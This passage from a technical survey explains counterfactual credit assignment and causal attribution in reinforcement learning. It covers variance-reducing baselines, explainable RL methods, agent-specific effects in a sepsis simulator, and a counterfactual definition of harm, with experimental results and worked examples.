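Sharing noise also limits the useful size of a group. In one experiment with 256 trajectories per update, RLB's variance was lowest with groups of four to eight and nearly three times as high with groups of 64. RLOO's variance kept falling as groups grew, but with groups of 64 it was still 3.4 times RLB's at a moderate noise level and 12.4 times at a higher one.

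### When a counterfactual model is easier to learn

A counterfactual model receives a recorded transition and predicts only how a different state or action would change the outcome. An ordinary model has to predict the whole outcome, including everything the agent can't affect. In a game with random obstacles, the ordinary model must learn how often and where each obstacle appears, while the counterfactual model can copy the obstacle from the record.

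Kim and colleagues turn this into a theorem about models trained on pairs of transitions that share the same noise. Suppose that one of |Ω| candidate models is exactly right. After training on N pairs, the expected error, measured as a squared Hellinger distance between 0 and 1, is at most

(1 + ln |Ω|)/N.

This bound doesn't depend on how complicated the noise is. An ordinary model trained on the same 2N transitions has to estimate the distribution of at least the part of the noise that can be determined from a transition. If that part has enough possible values and its distribution could be anything, the ordinary model's worst-case error is larger. With 1,000 candidate models, 269 pairs and 269 possible noise values are enough to guarantee this at the first step of an episode.

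The theorem compares the counterfactual model's upper bound with the ordinary model's worst case, so an ordinary model may do better when the noise is simple. Pairs with the same noise also normally require a simulator that can run the same moment twice. When such pairs are unavailable, Kim and colleagues train an ordinary diffusion model and invert it, as described in the previous section. This still requires learning the ordinary model first, although errors in its noise distribution can cancel out.

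### Experiments with luck

In the first experiment, the agent sees a number c from −10 to 10 and has to choose the same number as its action a. The reward is

σ² − (c − a − u)²,

where u is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The best policy earns zero on average, but at σ = 60 the luck is far larger than any effect of the action. The table gives the variance of the policy gradient for a policy that chooses at random, and the size of the bias relative to the true gradient. "Simulator" means that the method could run the true environment again from the same state.

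| Method | Variance, σ = 30 | Variance, σ = 60 | Relative bias, σ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 21,122 | 301,493 | unbiased |
| RLOO, simulator | 18,794 | 268,276 | unbiased |
| RLOO, learned model | 18,539 | 265,281 | 1.79 |
| Counterfactual credit assignment | 8,465 | 121,238 | 8.70 |
| RLB, simulator | 1,551 | 5,989 | unbiased |
| RLB, learned model | 1,551 | 5,987 | 0.003 |

RLB's variance was about one forty-fifth of RLOO's at the higher noise level. But the problem suits RLB exceptionally well because the recorded outcome is a + u. Subtracting the action recovers the noise exactly, so the counterfactual model only has to learn to add and subtract.

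Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) proposed an earlier method, counterfactual credit assignment (CCA), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. CCA learns a baseline from information about what happened later in the episode, rather than generating alternative trajectories. In the wind example, a baseline that uses the wind can subtract 10 in a tailwind and −10 in a headwind, which removes the effect of luck. If the baseline used the return, it would also subtract the effect of the action, and the agent would learn nothing. An extra training loss therefore penalizes using later information that reveals the action.

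CCA needs neither a simulator nor a model of the environment, but its updates are biased if the extra loss doesn't fully work. The bias in the table, nearly nine times the size of the gradient, comes from a reproduction by Kim and colleagues, who adapted the method to their own version of the task. They also found that CCA's results varied widely between runs, and suggest that balancing the two training goals made it unstable.

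In a second experiment, many agents share a reward, so each agent's luck consists of what the others do. With K agents, RLB with a simulator and m = 4 needs 1 + 3K runs of the environment per update, or 181 runs for 60 agents. CCA did better than this version of RLB for the same number of runs. With learned counterfactual models, RLB needed only one real run per update and outperformed CCA.

Kim and colleagues also tested delayed rewards. In one task, the agent has to pick up a key, pass a series of distracting random rewards and later use the key to open a door to a treasure. RLB with a learned model succeeded 98.2% of the time, and PPO, a widely used policy gradient method that doesn't use counterfactuals, succeeded 98.1% of the time. In a task that interleaves several delayed choices, RLB succeeded nearly 100% of the time, more often than any other method tested.

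### The dinosaur game

Chrome Dino, the game described in the previous section, was the hardest test for learned counterfactuals. The model had only ordinary recordings to learn from. The table shows averages and standard deviations over 15 training runs.

| Method | Collisions per 100 obstacles | Decisions survived |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 7.57 ± 3.47 | 72.4 ± 18.6 |
| RLOO, simulator | 7.31 ± 14.21 | 103.6 ± 29.0 |
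| RLOO, learned model | 7.89 ± 14.10 | 97.5 ± 28.2 |
| RLB, simulator | 3.29 ± 0.36 | 113.9 ± 7.9 |
| RLB, learned model | 3.77 ± 1.15 | 109.0 ± 18.9 |

The standard deviations for RLOO are about twice its average collision rates, which suggests that a few runs failed badly while most did well. RLB's main advantage may be reliability. PPO's collision rate, which Kim and colleagues report only in an appendix, was 3.27 ± 0.86, about the same as RLB's. The results show that counterfactual baselines improve on closely related methods, but not that they are the best way to learn this game.

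Training with learned counterfactuals was also slow. A hundred policy updates took 75 minutes with RLB's learned model, 59 with RLOO's and about 7 with the simulator. In tests over eight decisions, 9.9% of the generated frames had a missing or invented obstacle. Doubling the number of inversion steps reduced the share to 3.9% but took nearly twice as long.

All these experiments use noise that is independent from one step to the next. Kim and colleagues leave persistent hidden variables to future work, so RLB doesn't yet cover problems in which replaying an episode can reveal a lasting fact, such as where an unseen cart started.

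### Why training tolerates an arbitrary causal model

Many causal models can fit the same transition probabilities but disagree about counterfactuals. Kim and colleagues prove that this disagreement doesn't bias RLB, because exact counterfactuals from any such model with independent noise give the right policy gradient on average.

A policy gradient depends only on the average effects of actions on the return, which the transition probabilities determine. The two coin models illustrate this. In one, the outcome is Y = U whatever the action, where U is a fair coin flip. In the other, Y = U ⊕ a, so changing the action always reverses the outcome. If the return is Y and we compare action 1 with action 0 under the same noise, the difference is always 0 in the first model and is 1 or −1 with equal probability in the second. Both differences average to zero, which is the true effect of the action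 on the expected return.

The choice of model does change the variance of the difference, which is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second, compared with 0.5 if each action has its own noise. A badly chosen model can therefore give a higher variance than not sharing noise.

How much this matters in practice depends on the environment. Kim and colleagues tested it on RiverSwim, a task in which an agent swims against a current to reach a large reward. They used the Gumbel-max model and versions of Luczkow's construction that list the next states in different orders. All of them gave almost exactly the right average gradient. Compared with RLOO, they barely changed the gradient's variance for a random policy and roughly halved it for a nearly optimal one. The variance differed only slightly between models.

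Two causal models can agree on average outcomes and still disagree about a single episode. After any single toss, the two coin models give opposite answers about what the other action would have done. An agent could train successfully with either model, so its success wouldn't show which answer is true. To say whether an action made the difference in a particular episode, we need either a reason to believe one causal model over the others or an answer on which all the models compatible with the data agree.

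## Attributing outcomes to an agent's actions

People often want to know what an agent changed during an episode. They can answer this with a causal model only if they specify what the agent would have done instead, because the same action can have a large effect compared with one alternative and none compared with another.

### Compared with what?

Suppose cart 1 can also reverse, and the agent's policy is to drive forward when the carts touch and wait otherwise. The carts start at cells 3 and 4. The agent pushes, and cart 2 moves two cells to cell 6. The carts no longer touch, so the agent waits during the second step, and cart 2 ends at cell 6. The table lists three answers to how far the first push moved cart 2.

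| Comparison | What would have happened | Average final cell of cart 2 | Effect of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another action (reverse) | The carts separate, so the agent then waits | 4 | 2 |
| No action | The carts still touch, so the agent pushes in the second step | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| Default policy (always drive forward) | The agent pushes first, as it did | 6 | 0 |

The value in the second row isn't a whole number because the record doesn't show whether a push in the second step would have been long or short.

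All three answers are correct. Someone deciding whether to block the agent's first action needs the second row, which shows that blocking it would have achieved almost nothing. Someone checking whether the agent did worse than a standard controller needs the third. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, make a similar point about medicine. The natural comparison for a drug is a placebo, but for a doctor accused of negligence it is standard clinical practice.

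In the second row, we also assume that the agent would have kept following its policy. If we instead keep its second action as the recorded wait, cart 2 stays at cell 4 and the effect of the push is 2 again.

### Explaining behaviour with a given graph

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, use an action influence model to explain why an agent chose an action. This is an SCM in which each edge is labelled with an action, and a variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. An expert draws the graph, and regression fits the equations to the agent's experience during training.

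The main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine state variables. To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the program follows the graph from that action to the rewards. More depots allow more army units, which destroy more enemy units and buildings. For longer chains, the explanation includes only the beginning and the end.

For a "why not" question, the program works out the conditions under which the other action would have been the better choice and reports how they differ from the actual ones. Asked why the agent didn't build barracks, it contrasts the one supply depot the agent has with the three it would need before barracks became the better choice. This counterfactual is looser than those in earlier sections because the program doesn't infer any noise from the episode. The answer therefore describes the agent's preferences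 in a type of situation rather than what would have happened in that game.

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people recruited online, divided equally between four groups. One group saw only video of the game. A second also received explanations from an earlier method, which named the relevant variables. The other two received causal explanations, one group in a short form and the other in a detailed form that broke actions into smaller ones. Participants watched five clips and could ask "why" and "why not" questions about each. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0.

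| Group | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Short causal explanations | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Video only | 8.53 |

Participants given short causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given only video (p = 0.006) or relevant variables (p = 0.034), but those given detailed causal explanations did not. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8 points, so the video-only group had learned very little.

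On a scale from 1 to 5, participants also rated the short causal explanations 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than the relevant-variable ones for completeness, satisfaction and sufficient detail. Ratings of how well they understood the explanations did not differ significantly, and neither did any of the four measures of trust in the agent.

The study shows that these explanations help people predict an agent, but not that the explanations are correct. An expert had put knowledge of the game into the graph, so participants may have improved partly by learning how StarCraft works. A comparison group that saw the same graph without explanations of the agent's choices could have separated the effect of learning the game from the effect of the explanations.

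### Learning the graph as well

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) learns an environment-level graph with conditional independence tests, as in the methods described earlier. An expert therefore doesn't have to draw the graph, though someone still has to choose the variables. The method then trains a network to predict each variable from its parents. The network's attention weights depend on the action, so dropping parents with low weights gives a smaller graph for each action.

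To explain an agent's choice, the program uses the learned model and the agent's policy to simulate several steps. It then links the graphs for those steps and highlights every path from the current state to a reward. In a simulated moon landing, one such path runs from the engines to the lander's velocities, then to its angle and its distance from the target.

Yu and colleagues checked the action-specific graphs in a small environment they designed to contain misleading correlations. Their method identified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly, compared with 97.0% for learning a separate graph for each action and 90.0% for using attention without first learning a graph. In a StarCraft task, attention alone also produced absurd explanations, such as the claim that the number of supply depots grows naturally with time.

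The learned graph for that task had no edge from the number of workers to the amount of money, even though workers collect the minerals that serve as money. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent rarely having built extra workers. An explanation of what more workers would have achieved would therefore leave out their main benefit. It would still reflect what the agent had learned, since the agent trained on the same model, but it would be wrong about the game.

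In four environments, agents trained with the model earned about as much reward as agents trained with dense models.

### CausalXRL

In some games a player controls many units at once, so labelling each edge with one action isn't practical. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) instead describes the game by a few quantities that experts choose, such as the number of barracks on each side. For every pair, it uses a sum of many small regression trees to estimate how much a change in one quantity would alter the next change in the other, with the remaining quantities held fixed. It draws an edge if the middle 95% of the estimated effects lies entirely above or below zero.

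This method produces a global graph from all the recorded games, and the same trees produce a local model for a single game state, with a weight on each edge for that situation. In one state of MicroRTS, a small strategy game, the local model linked blue's barracks to more blue ranged units, and more blue ranged units to fewer red heavy units. Blue went on to build a ranged unit, which destroyed a red heavy unit.

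An edge of this kind reflects both the rules of the game and the habits of both players. If red usually responds to ranged units by building fewer heavy units, the estimated effect includes that response. The estimates also depend on the assumption that the chosen quantities include every common cause.

To test whether the models matched the agents' behaviour, the researchers used them to predict the agents' actions. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

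| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| LunarLander | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| PongDuel | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 |

CausalXRL did best in all but the simplest environment. A sum of many trees is a stronger predictor than a single tree, so some of this lead may not come from the causal graph. The test also excluded steps where the action had no parents in the graph. The speed advantage is clearer, since learning the MicroRTS-Lite graph took 0.5 seconds, against 7.4 and 20.9 seconds for two standard methods based on independence tests.

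Eight experienced players of strategy games then predicted what would happen a few steps after a given state. All eight were right when they could see the local model, but only four were right when they could instead see earlier states and scores for each feature's importance. They also gave the local models average trust ratings above 4 out of 5, but there was no comparison group, so this doesn't contradict the lack of an effect on trust in the StarCraft study. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory and describe their models as proxies for the policy's behaviour that don't recover the agent's internal reasoning.

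### Effects that pass through other agents

An action can change an outcome through its effect on the environment or through how others respond to it. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an AI system that recommends sepsis treatments, which a clinician can override. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died, but would probably have lived if it had recommended E. Treatment E may be better for the patient, or it may be no better but would have prompted the clinician to override it. The total effect is the same in both cases, but the first reflects much worse on the AI's recommendation.

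To measure the part that passes through the clinician, they compare three worlds that share the same noise:

- In the first, the AI recommends E and everyone responds as they naturally would.
- The second is what actually happened.
- In the third, the AI recommends C and then repeats its recorded actions, but the clinician takes the actions from the first world.

The clinician-specific effect is the outcome in the third world minus the outcome in the second. The same definition works for any group of agents. Members of the group take their actions from the first world, and everyone else repeats their recorded actions.

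An older approach, path-specific effects, switches off some edges of the causal graph and measures the effect carried by the remaining edges. It needs only two worlds but can give misleading results here. For example, suppose a clinician looks only at the patient's condition, never at the recommendation. If we switch off the edge from the AI's first recommendation to the patient, the patient's condition stays as recorded, so the clinician never responds and the effect is always zero, even though treatment E could have changed the patient's condition and therefore the clinician's later decisions. If we leave that edge on, the measure can be positive even for a clinician who never overrides anything.

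Triantafyllou and colleagues tested this in a sepsis simulator where a parameter set how much the clinician trusted the AI. They selected 9,197 alternative actions from failed treatments, each of which would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. As trust increased, the average clinician-specific effect of the AI's actions fell, reaching zero when the clinician always followed the AI. The path-specific measure stayed above zero even then. At a trust level of 0.6, nearly 40% of the AI's selected actions still had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In many of these cases, the clinician's response alone would have been enough to save the patient.

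### Dividing the total effect

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, split the whole effect into parts. Let Y(a, L) be the expected outcome, given the record, with action a followed by later actions L. The recorded action is a, the alternative is a′, and L′ is what all the agents would have done after a′. Adding and subtracting Y(a, L′) gives

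Y(a′, L′) − Y(a, L) = [Y(a, L′) − Y(a, L)] + [Y(a′, L′) − Y(a, L′)].

The left side is the total counterfactual effect. The first bracket is the total agent-specific effect, which passes only through later decisions. The second is the part that passes through the environment's state.

In the cart episode, let the alternative be to wait in the first step. The later decisions are then the agent's own.

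| First action | Second action | Average final cell of cart 2 |
|---|---|---|
| push | wait (recorded) | 6 |
| wait | push (natural response) | 5.9 |
| push | push | 6 |
| wait | wait | 4 |

The total effect of waiting is 5.9 − 6 = −0.1. The agent-specific part is 6 − 6 = 0, because a second push would have missed cart 2 at cell 6. The state part is 5.9 − 6 = −0.1.

Waiting with the second action held at its recorded value has an effect of 4 − 6 = −2. This effect can't be used as the state part, because 0 and −2 don't add up to −0.1. A simulated delivery task showed the same mismatch.

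Adding and subtracting Y(a′, L) instead also splits the total exactly. Waiting then has an effect of −2 through the state, and the agent's later push adds 5.9 − 4 = 1.9. The later push makes up for nearly all the lost movement in this version but contributes nothing in the first, so any percentages from such a decomposition depend on which version the analyst chose.

In one simulated sepsis case, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation at step 10 and treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden it and given vasopressors instead of mechanical ventilation, treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. Of this effect, 0.374 (45.6%) passes through later decisions by the clinician and the AI, and 0.446 (54.4%) through the patient's condition.

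To divide the 0.374 between the two decision makers, Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It adds the agents to the group one at a time, records how much each addition changes the effect, and averages over all the orders. For two agents, the AI's share is

½ · effect(AI) + ½ · [effect(both) − effect(clinician)].

If neither agent's response changes the outcome alone but together they change it by 1, each agent is credited with 0.5. These shares always add up to the total effect, whereas the sum of the separate effects differed from the total by up to 95% in the sepsis experiments.

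In the example, the AI's later responses account for 26.5% of the total effect. A clinician who had never worked with this version of the AI might have been unable to foresee them. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician should then bear 73.5% of the blame instead of all of it. This reduction depends on the moral rule that people aren't to blame for what they couldn't have foreseen, as well as on the causal calculation.

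The method divides the state part differently, giving each state a share based on how much knowing the noise at that step would reduce uncertainty about this part of the effect. In the sepsis case, nearly all of the state part went to the patient's state at step 13. These shares measure information, so an important event that was certain to happen gets no share. If everything is deterministic, the method can't divide the state part.

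The delivery task also shows a limit of the agent shares. A language model gave instructions to two simulated workers, and the experimenters forced one worker to pick up a green object instead of a pink one. The language model changed its delivery instruction in response, but its share of the effect was zero because it influences the environment only through the workers. The method therefore assigns no responsibility for the effect to a manager who only gives orders.

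### Harm

Richens and colleagues use the same kind of comparison to define harm. An action harms someone to the extent that they would have been better off under a default action. If U is the person's utility, the harm of an action is the expected value, given what happened, of

max(0, U under the default − U as it happened).

Benefit is defined in the same way as harm, but with the two terms swapped. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in exchange for an equal amount of extra benefit.

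Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The default is no treatment, and utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death.

| | Survival | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

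The harm of treatment 2 is the probability that a patient would have survived untreated but dies from the treatment, which is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Richens and colleagues report that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. Subtracting λ times the harm from an agent's utility can give it the same preference. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

The main objection to comparing outcomes in this way is that it gives the wrong answer when something else would have caused the same damage. Suppose cart 2 carries a fragile load and loses 1 unit of value for every cell it moves. The first push reduced its value by 2 units. Compared with waiting, however, the push did only 0.1 units of harm, because the agent would otherwise have pushed in the next step. Failures to act cause a similar problem. If the default is no treatment, a doctor who withholds a standard treatment does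 no harm by this measure, although most people would disagree.

Richens and colleagues reply that these are familiar puzzles about actual causes, and that a formal causal analysis can resolve them. They say the doctor's default should be standard care. For cases like the carts, they offer a version of the definition that counts an action's effects only along chosen causal paths. If we ignore the path through the agent's second action by holding that action at its recorded value, waiting, the harm of the first push is 2. This reply seems right, but someone still has to justify the default and the choice of paths on grounds outside the causal model.

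### How an error changes the verdict

Attributing an outcome to an action requires a correct causal graph, which the agent's own data may not provide. The cart agent in this section pushes only when the carts touch. As the background section showed, the minimal graph for such data has no arrow from the action to cart 2, because the positions already determine the action. That graph implies that cart 2 would have moved to cell 6 whatever the agent did, so all three comparisons would give the push an effect of zero, although its true effect compared with reversing was two cells.

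A missing common cause can even reverse the sign of an action's estimated effect, as in the clinic's records described earlier. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which doctors give aggressive treatment to the patients who seem most ill, for reasons the records omit. Severe cases tend to end badly with or without the treatment, so an analyst who has only the records could blame a helpful treatment for the poor outcomes.

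Even with the right graph, compatible SCMs can imply different conclusions about whether an action caused an outcome. Both treatments for the disease above have 80% survival, against 50% without treatment, so a trial that recorded only survival would show no difference between them. These survival rates are consistent with an expected harm anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Treatment 2's expected harm of 0.1 comes from the description of how it works.

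To get a single answer, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume noise monotonicity, which means that, for some fixed order of outcomes, a higher noise value never produces a lower outcome. This amounts to Luczkow's construction with a chosen order of states. For the two treatments, the assumption implies that everyone who would have survived untreated also survives treatment. The harm of treatment 2 would then be zero, and the distinction the definition was meant to capture would disappear.

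Triantafyllou and colleagues measured how much error a wrong order causes in a task where six agents move through a network and the true model is known. Some wrong orders caused large errors in the agent-specific effects. Reversing the correct order caused only small errors, as expected, because the reversed order pairs the same outcomes. In the sepsis simulator, where the true order is unknown, the main trends held under five other randomly chosen orders. This is reassuring about averages over thousands of actions, but not about the result for a single action. They suggest using bounds over all compatible models, which would be safer for individual cases, though the shares might then no longer add up to the total.

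Even when the graph and the SCM are both right, the harm attributed to an action depends on what it is compared with. Treatment 1 does no harm compared with no treatment. If treatment 2 is the standard instead, and the two treatments' outcomes are independent, 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of patients would die under treatment 1 but survive under treatment 2. The expected harm of treatment 1 is then 0.16, even though both treatments save the same number of people.
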